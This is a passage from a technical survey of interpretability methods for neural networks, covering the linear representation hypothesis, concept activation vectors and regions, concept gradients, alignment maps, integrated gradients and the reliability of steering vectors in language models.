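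A concept can also have a perfect linear encoding without affecting the network's output. Suppose one coordinate records the whiteness of a bird's breast, another records the length of its bill, and the gull score is three times the bill length. A probe can read the whiteness without error, and whitening the breast by one unit always moves the activation by (1, 0), but the slope of the score in that direction is zero. If birds with breasts one unit whiter have bills half a unit longer on average, the covariance formula gives the displacement (1, ½) and a slope of 1.5. This slope correctly describes how the score varies with whiteness across birds, even though deleting the whiteness coordinate would not change any bird's score.

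The methods covered so far need different assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes about the concept |
|---|---|
| TCAV | Linearly decodable, with a common direction |
| Difference of means | Common direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Common direction for each feature |
| Concept Gradients | Decodable by a function that has a gradient |
| Steering with a fixed vector | Common direction, and the network uses it |

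Methods that compute slopes don't need to assume that the network uses the concept, because the gradient ∇f tests this. But the test covers only the chosen displacement. If the network encodes the concept in some other way, the slope can be zero even though the network uses it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 for the claim that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that used the term, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector.

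The three forms that Kiho Park and colleagues distinguish correspond roughly to three of the assumptions above. If a(x) is the activation for a text x, we can write them as follows:

- Subspace form: a("queen") − a("king") points in the same direction v as a("woman") − a("man").
- Measurement form: the dot product w·a(x) gives the degree of the concept, for some vector w.
- Intervention form: a("king") + αv is close to a("queen"), for some number α.

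The subspace form concerns a common direction, and the measurement form concerns linear decodability. The intervention form adds that moving the activation along v has the expected effect. Lee and colleagues connect the forms by using the same vector to measure the concept and to intervene on it. If w = v, adding αv raises the measurement by α‖v‖², which is positive for positive α. But an ordinary probe learns its own w, so the measurement rises by αw·v, which may be small. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best directions for probing and steering differed, which suggests that the difference between w and v matters in practice.

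Under the strong version of the hypothesis, all the features that a network uses have linear directions, but several counterexamples contradict this. Under the weak version, some features do. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". A user who wants the derivative for "white breast" also can't tell from the weak version whether that concept has a linear direction.

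One proposal is that each claim about linear representation should name one model, one layer, one concept and one set of inputs. The concept is then linearly represented if some linear function of the layer's activation predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the network uses that representation is separate, and researchers have to test it by changing the activation.

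The evidence they collected shows why these details matter:

| Encoding | Concept | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 Small, Pythia |
| Linear | Location of places, release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia |
| Linear | Gender, plurals, translation, country and capital | Llama 2 7B, final layer |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
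| Concentric layers | Position in a sequence | Small recurrent networks |
| No linear encoding found | Companies and their chief executives | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

The difference in how capitals and chief executives are encoded seems to depend on the training data. In the study in the last row, linear encodings tended to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training text, but not for pairs that rarely do.

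A small change in how we define a concept can also change the result. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but classified them as the current player's or the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. This makes sense if the network encodes whose stone it is, because the stone's colour then also depends on whose turn it is. To make a stone "more black", we would have to move the activation one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. These movements average to zero, so a single vector for "black" would be useless even though the network has all the information needed to determine the colour.

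*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why training produces linear encodings. It studies a simplified language model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), where λ is again the context vector and γ(y) is the vector of token y.

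Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "woman" against "man" are the same as those of "queen" against "king". The differences γ(woman) − γ(man) and γ(queen) − γ(king) then have the same dot product with every such context vector. The two differences are therefore equal within the subspace those vectors span, so gender has a common direction there. The log-odds match if the concepts are independent, which is rarely true of real text. Jiang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent aligns the differences without this condition, although their proof uses a simplified training objective and fixed context vectors.

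Like the causal inner product, this theory covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. A user who computes slopes in a middle layer therefore has to rely on experiments with that layer rather than on the theory.

### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) that we shouldn't expect concepts to be linearly decodable even where classes are. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so training has to make the classes linearly separable just before it. Training doesn't require the same for a concept like "striped", which in their example applies to tigers and zebras but not to the other two classes, lions and cows.

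Suppose the activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The mean activation is (0, 0) for both groups, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction.

Their method assumes only that activations close to each other in a dense region tend to agree on whether the concept is present. A kernel function measures how close two activations are. The concept density at an activation h is the average closeness of h to the examples with the concept, minus its average closeness to the examples without it. In practice, they fit a support vector machine with a kernel, which needs only some of the examples and can draw a curved boundary. The concept activation region is the part of activation space that this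 classifier assigns to the concept. In place of the TCAV score, they compute

TCAR = (number of images of the class inside the region) / (number of images of the class).

They tested the method on handwritten digits, recordings of heartbeats and the bird photographs, training each classifier on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared both scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human labels. The correlations were:

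| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR reflects the link between classes and concepts more faithfully, and that the networks learned the concepts as intended. The higher accuracy is good evidence that many concepts can be decoded, but not linearly. The correlations are not evidence about what the networks do with the concepts, because the TCAR formula doesn't use ∇f or anything else that depends on the layers after the chosen one. If we replaced those layers with ones that give every bird the same score, TCAR wouldn't change. A perfect concept classifier would always get a correlation of 1, since TCAR would then equal the share of images with the concept.

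The TCAV score is supposed to measure how a network's prediction of a class responds to a concept, rather than how often the concept appears in that class. Nearly every photographed bird has a beak, so "beak" should have a TCAR score near 1 for every species, although a beak hardly helps to tell them apart. When TCAV gave American crows a high score for yellow wings, Crabbé and van der Schaar counted this as an error. It may well be one, but the crows' lack of yellow wings doesn't prove it. We would have to check how the network responds to yellow.

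The same problem affects Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer using data on 171,942 men. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5 using two measurements called Gleason scores. The network's inputs included both scores but not the grade. Classifiers could recognise each grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, and higher grades had higher TCAR scores among the men who died. Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as a sign that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But the grade is a simple function of two inputs, so classifiers might recognise it just as well from an untrained network's activations. The TCAR scores show that men with higher grades die more often, which is a fact about the patients.

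We can still get a derivative from a region, because the concept density has a gradient whenever the kernel does. With the common radial kernel, which depends only on the distance between activations, this gradient points towards nearby examples with the concept and away from nearby examples without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the gradient to find the pixels that matter for recognising a concept, but it could also serve as ∇g in the formula for Concept Gradients.

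Even with a flexible g, we would still have to choose a displacement. For the four animals, the function g = a₁a₂ is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. At the lion, (1, −1), its gradient is (−1, 1), so the shortest displacement that raises g at unit rate is (−½, ½), which moves the lion partly towards the tiger and partly towards the zebra. If the tiger score is a₁ + a₂, the two effects cancel and the derivative is 0. Moving only towards the tiger, along (0, 1), or only towards the zebra, along (−1, 0), raises g at the same rate but gives derivatives of 1 and −1 respectively.

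### Days of the week and other curves

Some concepts have a displacement that turns steadily as the concept changes. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models encode the days of the week on a circle. To see what this means for a derivative, suppose the days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the activation (1, 0) and Tuesday about 51 degrees further round, at (0.62, 0.78). If θ is the angle, the activation is (cos θ, sin θ), and the displacement for "one day later" is

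v = (2π/7)(−sin θ, cos θ).

If a model encodes the days of the week as evenly spaced points counterclockwise around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), the derivative of position with respect to the day is (0, 0.90) on Monday and (−0.70, 0.56) on Tuesday. No single direction can replace these vectors. Seven steps return to Monday, so the average movement from one day to the next is zero.

Let the output be a score for "Monday" equal to the first coordinate of the activation. Its derivative per day is 0.70 on Sunday, 0 on Monday and −0.70 on Tuesday. All three are correct, because the score rises until Monday, peaks there and then falls. With g as the angle in days, Concept Gradients gives the same values, since the gradient of the angle is at right angles to the radius. But a user who trains g to predict day numbers from 1 to 7 would have problems at the weekend, where the number has to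 drop from 7 back to 1. For steps of a day or more, the straight line along v leaves the circle, so the movement has to follow the circle instead.

Defining the concept as a single day, such as "Tuesday", can again restore a fixed direction. Each day is a corner of a seven-sided figure, so a straight line can separate Tuesday from the other six, and TCAV can compute the output's sensitivity to "Tuesday". But that sensitivity is the effect of moving towards Tuesday's side of the figure, not of moving the date forward by a day.

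Researchers disagree about whether such circles count against the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to its strong version. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call them multidimensional linear features and say that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses in a non-linear encoding. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear function can recover both cos θ and sin θ from the activation. But no linear function of the activation gives the number of days since Monday, which is the variable we wanted to differentiate with respect to.

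The concentric encoding in small recurrent networks is harder to describe as linear. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained these networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded which symbol it was and whose order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. Changing a symbol's position therefore means stretching or shrinking its vector, which moves the vector in a different direction for each symbol.

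### Overlapping directions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction but reject the idea that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model encodes more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Gao and colleagues use this overlap to explain why the same steering vector works on some texts and fails on others.

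The hypothesis starts from the difference between a text's activation before and after the text is rewritten to express the target concept. This difference, called the axis, is a weighted sum of concept directions, because rewriting a text to express one concept usually changes others too. A steering vector averaged over many texts will usually deviate from the axis of any particular text. According to the hypothesis, deviating in some directions around the axis helps the concept appear, while deviating in others suppresses it. The hypothesis is named for this arrangement of directions around an axis.

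They also prove that we can't reliably tell which directions help from the axis and the steering vector alone. For example, suppose three concepts in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An activation that moves by (0.6, 0.8) may have gained one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 units of the first and 0.8 of the second. The derivative of the output along this movement is the same in either case, so we can't tell which concepts it belongs to without further information.

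Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they reduced the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis, they had to steer more strongly before the concept appeared, and the text stayed coherent for longer. Texts with similar axes did not respond similarly to steering; the correlation between the similarity of their axes and the difference in the steering strength they required was −0.034.

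These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. Removing part of a vector also shortens it, and any shorter vector should take effect later and do less damage. It would help to know whether random vectors at right angles to the axis, with the same length as the part removed, have the same effect. Responses would also vary between texts even if a concept's direction were at right angles to all others, because ∇f changes between activations in a non-linear network. The distinction between the average steering vector and a text's own axis is more useful for concept derivatives, because both are possible displacements for the same concept and can give different slopes.

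### The non-linear representation dilemma

Allowing any function g that predicts the concept would accommodate curved encodings, but it can give badly misleading results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even with a test that changes activations instead of only decoding them.

The test asks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks has sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first name or the second. To find out whether a network computes this variable, the researchers proceed as follows:

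1. Run the network on two texts and record the activation for each at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to both activations.
3. In the list of numbers for one text, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the other text.
4. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Check whether the output is the one that the algorithm gives when we swap its variable in the same way.

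Researchers normally restrict φ to a rotation or another linear function, and train it so that the outputs match as often as possible. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
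- At every layer, each possible output has activations that produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an activation that is unique to its input contains all the information about that input. The map φ can in effect look up the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and write it into a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though φ is what computes the variable.

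The theorem requires the network to solve the task, so it covers only algorithms that already agree with the network on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues' experiments also included networks that can't do the task. They used maps made of invertible neural networks on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned to name the right person, but the maps reached a perfect match for untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only started to master the task after about 3,000 steps.

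A similar pattern appeared in a small network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, agreement with the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests the algorithm's variables are harder to reach there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. A randomly initialised version of the network still reached over 80 per cent agreement.

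An alignment map φ supplies both the concept function g and the displacement needed for a derivative. The coordinate assigned to the concept serves as g, and the inverse of φ determines how the activation moves when we change that coordinate and hold the others fixed. If we put no limits on φ, it can make an irrelevant concept look decisive.

Concept Gradients is less exposed to this danger in one respect, because Bai and colleagues train g only on concept labels. Researchers train φ to produce the right outputs, so it can learn the task itself, whereas g never sees whether the derivative comes out as expected. But labels alone leave the gradient of a flexible g almost completely free. Suppose an activation is a single number a, the output is 3a, and we have examples at whole numbers, each with the label a. The function

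g(a) = a + (s − 1) sin(2πa)/(2π)

fits every label exactly, whatever s is, because the sine is zero at whole numbers. Its slope at each example is s, so the derivative of the output with respect to the concept is 3/s. That is 3 for s = 1, 0.3 for s = 10 and −3 for s = −1. The first of these functions is a straight line and the others have needless wiggles, so most people would choose the line. In doing so, they rely on a preference for simple functions, which the labels don't supply.

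Checking g on new examples would expose wiggles between whole numbers, but not wiggles in directions in which real inputs never vary.

### Limits that restore content

Geiger, who helped develop the linear version of the test, and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that such tests are empty. In their view, any successful map gives some control over the network, so the network implements the algorithm in at least a minimal sense. A good explanation should also predict how the network behaves on inputs not used to find the map, which a map that works by looking up known inputs can't do. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on new variants of a task.

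Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. The flexible map failed on names that weren't in the training texts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. For an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, even the non-linear maps did no better than about 50 per cent. Geiger and colleagues interpret this as a general difficulty in learning such maps, but the same kind of map matched other algorithms almost perfectly, including in networks that couldn't do the task.

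Limiting the complexity of φ also helps. As the largest Pythia model learned to name the right person, the match under a linear map improved at a similar pace, while the match under the most flexible map looked perfect from the start. The linear map is therefore more informative. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found cases in which a linear map matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

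Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off earlier, and some of their remedies would work for a concept function. One is to also train the probe on arbitrary labels, to see how much it can learn without help from the network's encoding. Another is to report accuracy alongside the probe's complexity or the amount of data it needs. A user of Concept Gradients could start with a linear g and make it more flexible only while its accuracy on new kinds of images improves. They could also train g on a randomly initialised copy of the classifier. If g is just as accurate there, its accuracy is little evidence of what the classifier has learned.

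Evidence that a concept is linearly decodable at the chosen layer is a good reason to use a linear g, which has no wiggles. The user still has to choose a displacement, and for concepts like the days of the week, requiring a linear g would rule out the displacement they need.

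## Larger changes to a model's activations

Many questions about concepts involve large changes. Asking how a classifier would score a gull without its white breast means removing the concept entirely, and people who steer language models often make large changes to the activations. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that Concept Gradients describe only small changes, and say that predicting the effect of larger ones requires an analysis based on interventions.

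### Saturated outputs

Suppose a classifier computes the probability that a bird is a gull from the whiteness of its breast, c, as p = σ(10c − 5), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, or logistic function, that many probes use. For a bird with c = 1, the probability is 0.993 and its slope with respect to c is 10p(1 − p), or about 0.07. Removing the whiteness, by setting c to 0, lowers the probability to 0.007, whereas extrapolating from the slope would give about 0.93. The classification depends entirely on c, but the slope at c = 1 is close to zero because the output is saturated, meaning it has almost reached its maximum.

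The slope can also overestimate the effect of a larger change. At c = 0.5, the slope is 2.5, which implies that removing the remaining whiteness would lower the probability by 1.25, but the probability actually falls by 0.49.

We could avoid the problem here by differentiating 10c − 5, the score before the sigmoid, which has a slope of 10 everywhere. But hidden layers can saturate too. If a network computes the gull score as 1 − max(0, 1 − 5c), the score is 1 for any whiteness above 0.2. At c = 1 the slope is exactly zero, yet removing the whiteness lowers the score from 1 to 0. A conceptual sensitivity of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

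### Averaging slopes

One remedy is to average the slopes at several points. Bai and colleagues tried this with SmoothCG, which averages the Concept Gradient over several copies of the input, each with a small random perturbation. With eight samples per bird photograph, SmoothCG recovered slightly more of the annotators' attributes than the ordinary Concept Gradient at early layers and slightly fewer at late ones. Bai and colleagues judged the difference too small to justify the extra computation.

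This smoothing helps when the gradient jumps between neighbouring points. It does little about saturation, because the neighbours of a saturated point are usually saturated too. In the sigmoid example, random changes in c with a standard deviation of 0.01 would raise the average slope by only half a per cent.

Integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues used for sparse features, instead average the slopes all the way from a baseline a′ to the actual activation a. The contribution of coordinate i is

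IGᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂aᵢ(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the contributions add up to f(a) − f(a′), the full change in the output. Software averages the gradient over a finite number of points. Ten evenly spaced points between c = 0 and c = 1 give 0.987 for the sigmoid, which matches the true change to three decimal places. For image classifiers, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses 50 to 300 points and a black image as the baseline.

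Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, applied this to concepts by projecting the integrated gradients onto a concept activation vector v. One of their baselines is a − sv, which removes a chosen amount s of the concept. Along that path the average slope in the direction v is

[f(a) − f(a − sv)]/s,

so we can find it by running the later layers twice, without computing any gradients. In a network trained to recognise the orientation of a bar, ordinary conceptual sensitivity gave significant scores to irrelevant concepts, while the integrated version did not.

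*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) also replaces plain gradients with integrated ones, because plain gradients are too local. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds that a sensitivity measures how much the output would change if the concept changed, not how much the concept contributed to the current output. The two can differ greatly, as in the sigmoid example.

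However, integration requires a baseline, so we have to decide what a bird without the concept looks like. If removing the white breast also removes some of the white belly, the integral includes the effect of both. Integration accounts for curvature, but we still have to choose what else changes with the concept.

### A fixed step along a concept vector

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, developed a method called Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV) that skips the gradient altogether. They train a concept activation vector in the usual way, add a step of length α along it and measure the new output:

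s(x) = p(a + αv) − p(a).

Here v has length one and p is the predicted probability of the class. The score for a whole class is the share of images for which s(x) is at least zero, minus one half, so an irrelevant concept should score about zero. The test for chance measures how often new vectors trained on shuffled concept labels produce a class score at least as extreme.

The RCAV paper tests the method on images for which the true effect of a concept can be measured. One test used a network trained on microscope images of lymph nodes in which the contrast of the cancerous tissue had been increased. The true effect of contrast was the change in the network's prediction when the contrast of a test image was changed by 3 per cent. RCAV put 92 per cent of pairs of images in the right order of sensitivity, compared with 45 per cent for TCAV.

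That comparison comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. At the other three reported layers, TCAV ordered 68 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly and RCAV 83 to 91 per cent.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's linear approximation fails even for small changes, but their own results for different step lengths suggest another explanation:

| Step length α | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
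|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

Up to a step of 10, the average change grows in proportion to the step, as it would if the response were linear. A step of 0.1 should give nearly the same ranking as the derivative of the probability, and it already orders 81 per cent of pairs correctly. Longer steps seem to help somewhat, since the share rises to 94 per cent, but most of the gap between the methods must have a cause other than step length. One possible cause is that Pfau and colleagues scored TCAV by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the concept vector, which discards the gradient's length. That length can vary greatly between images, especially when some outputs are saturated.

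RCAV also gave fewer apparent false alarms. After correcting for multiple tests, it found no significant effect of colour on aprons or of texture on great white sharks, while TCAV found one at every layer tested. Much of this improvement came from the shuffled labels. Without the correction, switching RCAV to a t-test raised its rate of false alarms for sharks from 13 to 93 per cent. (These count as false alarms only if the network really ignores the texture of sharks, which nobody checked.)

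A finite step doesn't help if the vector points the wrong way. In a second test, with textures printed on pictures of clothing, RCAV ordered only 64 per cent of pairs correctly and worked at just two layers. Pfau and colleagues compared each image's activation before and after the texture changed, and found that no single direction described these differences well, so a longer step along v can't correct the problem.

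### The nearest activation with the wanted concept

Laguna and colleagues let the edit differ from image to image. A user supplies the value that a concept should have, and the method looks for an activation that gives this value and is otherwise as close as possible to the original:

1. Train a probe q that predicts the concepts from an activation.
2. Starting from the activation a, find the a′ that minimises λL(q(a′), c*) + d(a, a′), where c* is the wanted value, L penalises predictions that differ from it and d is a distance.
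3. Run the remaining layers on a′ and read off the new answer.

The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to reaching the wanted value c*. As λ grows, the problem approaches that of finding the nearest activation with q(a′) = c*.

For a small edit and Euclidean distance, this gives the same displacement as Concept Gradients. To first order, the shortest movement that raises the concept by a small amount δ is δ∇q/‖∇q‖², so the output changes by δ times the Concept Gradient. A finite λ leaves the direction the same but can leave the concept short of its target. With squared error and squared distance, for example, the concept moves only a fraction λ‖∇q‖²/(1 + λ‖∇q‖²) of the way.

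The two methods give different results for larger edits. The two-pixel photograph (1, 0) has the activation (1, 0). If the gull score is 2a₁ + a₂² and the contrast is a₁² − 4a₂, this photograph has a score of 2, a contrast of 1 and a Concept Gradient of 0.20. At that slope, raising the contrast to 6 would raise the score by 1. But the nearest activation with a contrast of 6 is about (1.67, −0.80), where the score is 3.98, so the true rise is almost twice as large.

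When a user corrects only some of several concepts, Laguna and colleagues set the targets for the other concepts to the probe's existing predictions. Their edits therefore resemble the joint slopes discussed earlier, which hold the other named concepts fixed.

They measure how well such corrections work by a quantity called intervenability:

average of [loss of the original answer − loss of the answer after the edit].

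The loss measures how far an answer is from the correct one, and the edits usually insert the true concept values. If an edit raises the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36, and this drop of 0.33 is counted in the average. Intervenability therefore measures whether correcting the concepts improves the answers, which isn't quite the same as whether the network uses them. A network can depend strongly on a concept and still have negative intervenability if it draws the wrong conclusion from that concept.

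Edits improved the answers of ordinary networks on animal photographs and synthetic data, and non-linear probes worked better than linear ones. On chest X-rays, edits of an ordinary network had no useful effect. The true concept values should have helped a great deal there, because the task was to say whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding and the concepts included findings such as fractures and pneumonia.

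Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts. Inaccurate probes may also have caused the edits to move the activations in poor directions. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of only 0.74 for the findings, compared with 0.99 for animal attributes.

They then retrained the later layers to give correct answers after edits. On the X-rays, the retrained network benefited from corrections more than a concept bottleneck model did, and its AUROC without corrections rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The retrained network is useful for a doctor who wants to correct it, but it doesn't explain the original network, because retraining changed how the later layers respond to the concepts.

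### Activations that no real input produces

No photograph can produce the edited activation (1.67, −0.80). Its second number is the product of the two pixels, so one of them would need a negative brightness. The later layers would compute a score of 3.98 from this activation, but we can't observe that behaviour on any real picture.

If we allow only activations that non-negative pixels can produce, the nearest one with a contrast of 6 is about (2.45, 0), and the score rises by 2.90 instead of 1.98. The derivative changes too, because the displacement of Concept Gradients, (0.1, −0.2), immediately makes the second number negative. The shortest displacement that non-negative pixels allow is (0.5, 0), which gives a derivative of 1 instead of 0.20. Even small steps can therefore reach activations that non-negative pixels cannot produce, although the risk is usually greater with larger steps.

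*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that edited activations often differ from natural ones across a wide range of methods. This can be harmless, for example if later layers don't respond to the difference. But an edit can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't. The output may then change as a researcher expected, even though the network never works that way on ordinary inputs. The paper also describes a training penalty that improved the results of interventions on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

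RCAV limits the risk of unrealistic activations only through its step size, α. Pfau and colleagues advise choosing α so that the predicted probabilities change by 0.001 to 0.1, but an activation can be unrealistic even when the output changes that little. Integrated gradients have a similar weakness, since most of the images between a black image and a photograph are unnaturally dark.

The distance term in Laguna and colleagues' method is a more direct safeguard. They plotted edited and original activations for the synthetic data along the two directions of greatest variation. With λ = 0.2, the edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals, but with λ = 0.4, many lay visibly outside the natural range. Their main experiments used λ = 0.8, and larger values made the edits more effective, so part of the benefit may have come from unrealistic activations. Euclidean distance also treats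 all directions alike, whereas the covariance-based distance described earlier would at least penalize unusual movements more heavily.

### When steering vectors fail

In language models, the most common large edit is a steering vector, which usually pushes every text's activation in the same direction by the same amount. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines how often this has the opposite of the intended effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat. It uses 36 sets of two-choice questions, and each set tests a behaviour such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones.

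For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions, each with one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't, and recorded the activation at layer 13 with each answer appended. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much it changed the difference between the two answers' scores (matching minus non-matching).

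The average effect was usually in the right direction, but the vector made the wanted answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. We can think of the share of questions where it made the wanted answer more likely as a version of the TCAV score for a finite step, because it measures how often moving along one vector raises the output.

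Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours were easy to steer. The first is how closely the individual differences align with their average, the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the steering vector shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

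The other property is how clearly the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means divided by their spread. For some behaviours that were hard to steer, the two sets overlapped along that vector, even though a linear classifier could separate them completely along another direction. This fits the finding that good directions for probing and steering often differ.

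Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, adding instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors could differ greatly, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was consistently better. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others.

Braun concludes that a single direction can't capture how unreliable behaviours are encoded. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The individual activation differences would also point in different directions if each pair of texts differed in many unrelated ways, even if the behaviour itself had a fixed direction. The changes in ∇f between texts, mentioned earlier, are another possible cause.

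*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the role of curvature. It computes the second derivatives of a behaviour's loss with respect to the steering vector and identifies the directions of strongest curvature. The vector's component along these directions made up only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length. Removing that component left the vector's direction almost unchanged (the cosine stayed above 0.974) but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4. Steering along these directions alone moved 53 to 100 per cent of inputs the wrong way, so a small component of a steering vector can do disproportionate harm.

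A single vector may also suit some regions of activation space better than others. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and found that the best steering direction within a cluster could differ substantially from the best direction overall. Its curved method often outperformed straight steering, but it did worse on a dataset about a model's willingness to accept correction, which was one of the datasets where the directions differed.

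### Following the curve of natural activations

If a concept's natural activations lie on a curve, we can move along the curve instead of cutting across it. In the earlier example, the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies. The midpoint of that line is much less like Tuesday or Wednesday than a point on the circle between those two days.

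Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve.

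They then compared two routes from a starting point a₀ = s(u₀) to an end point a₁ = s(u₁), as t runs from 0 to 1:

- Straight: (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁
- Along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

At 50 points on each route, they replaced the model's activation with the activation at that point and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes words unrelated to days became more likely than any single day.

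To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary answer probabilities. For two sets of probabilities p and q, they defined the distance as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if the sets are identical. The "deviation" in this table is the average distance from the outputs on a route to the nearest point on the second curve:

| Task | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
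|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the deviation was 2.8 times smaller along the curve, but it was still large for letters and ages. Following the curve made the outputs more natural, though some were still unusual.

They also worked backward, choosing a natural sequence of outputs, such as one that moves smoothly from Thursday to Sunday, and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.77 for days, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's answers, because the search didn't use the curve as a target.

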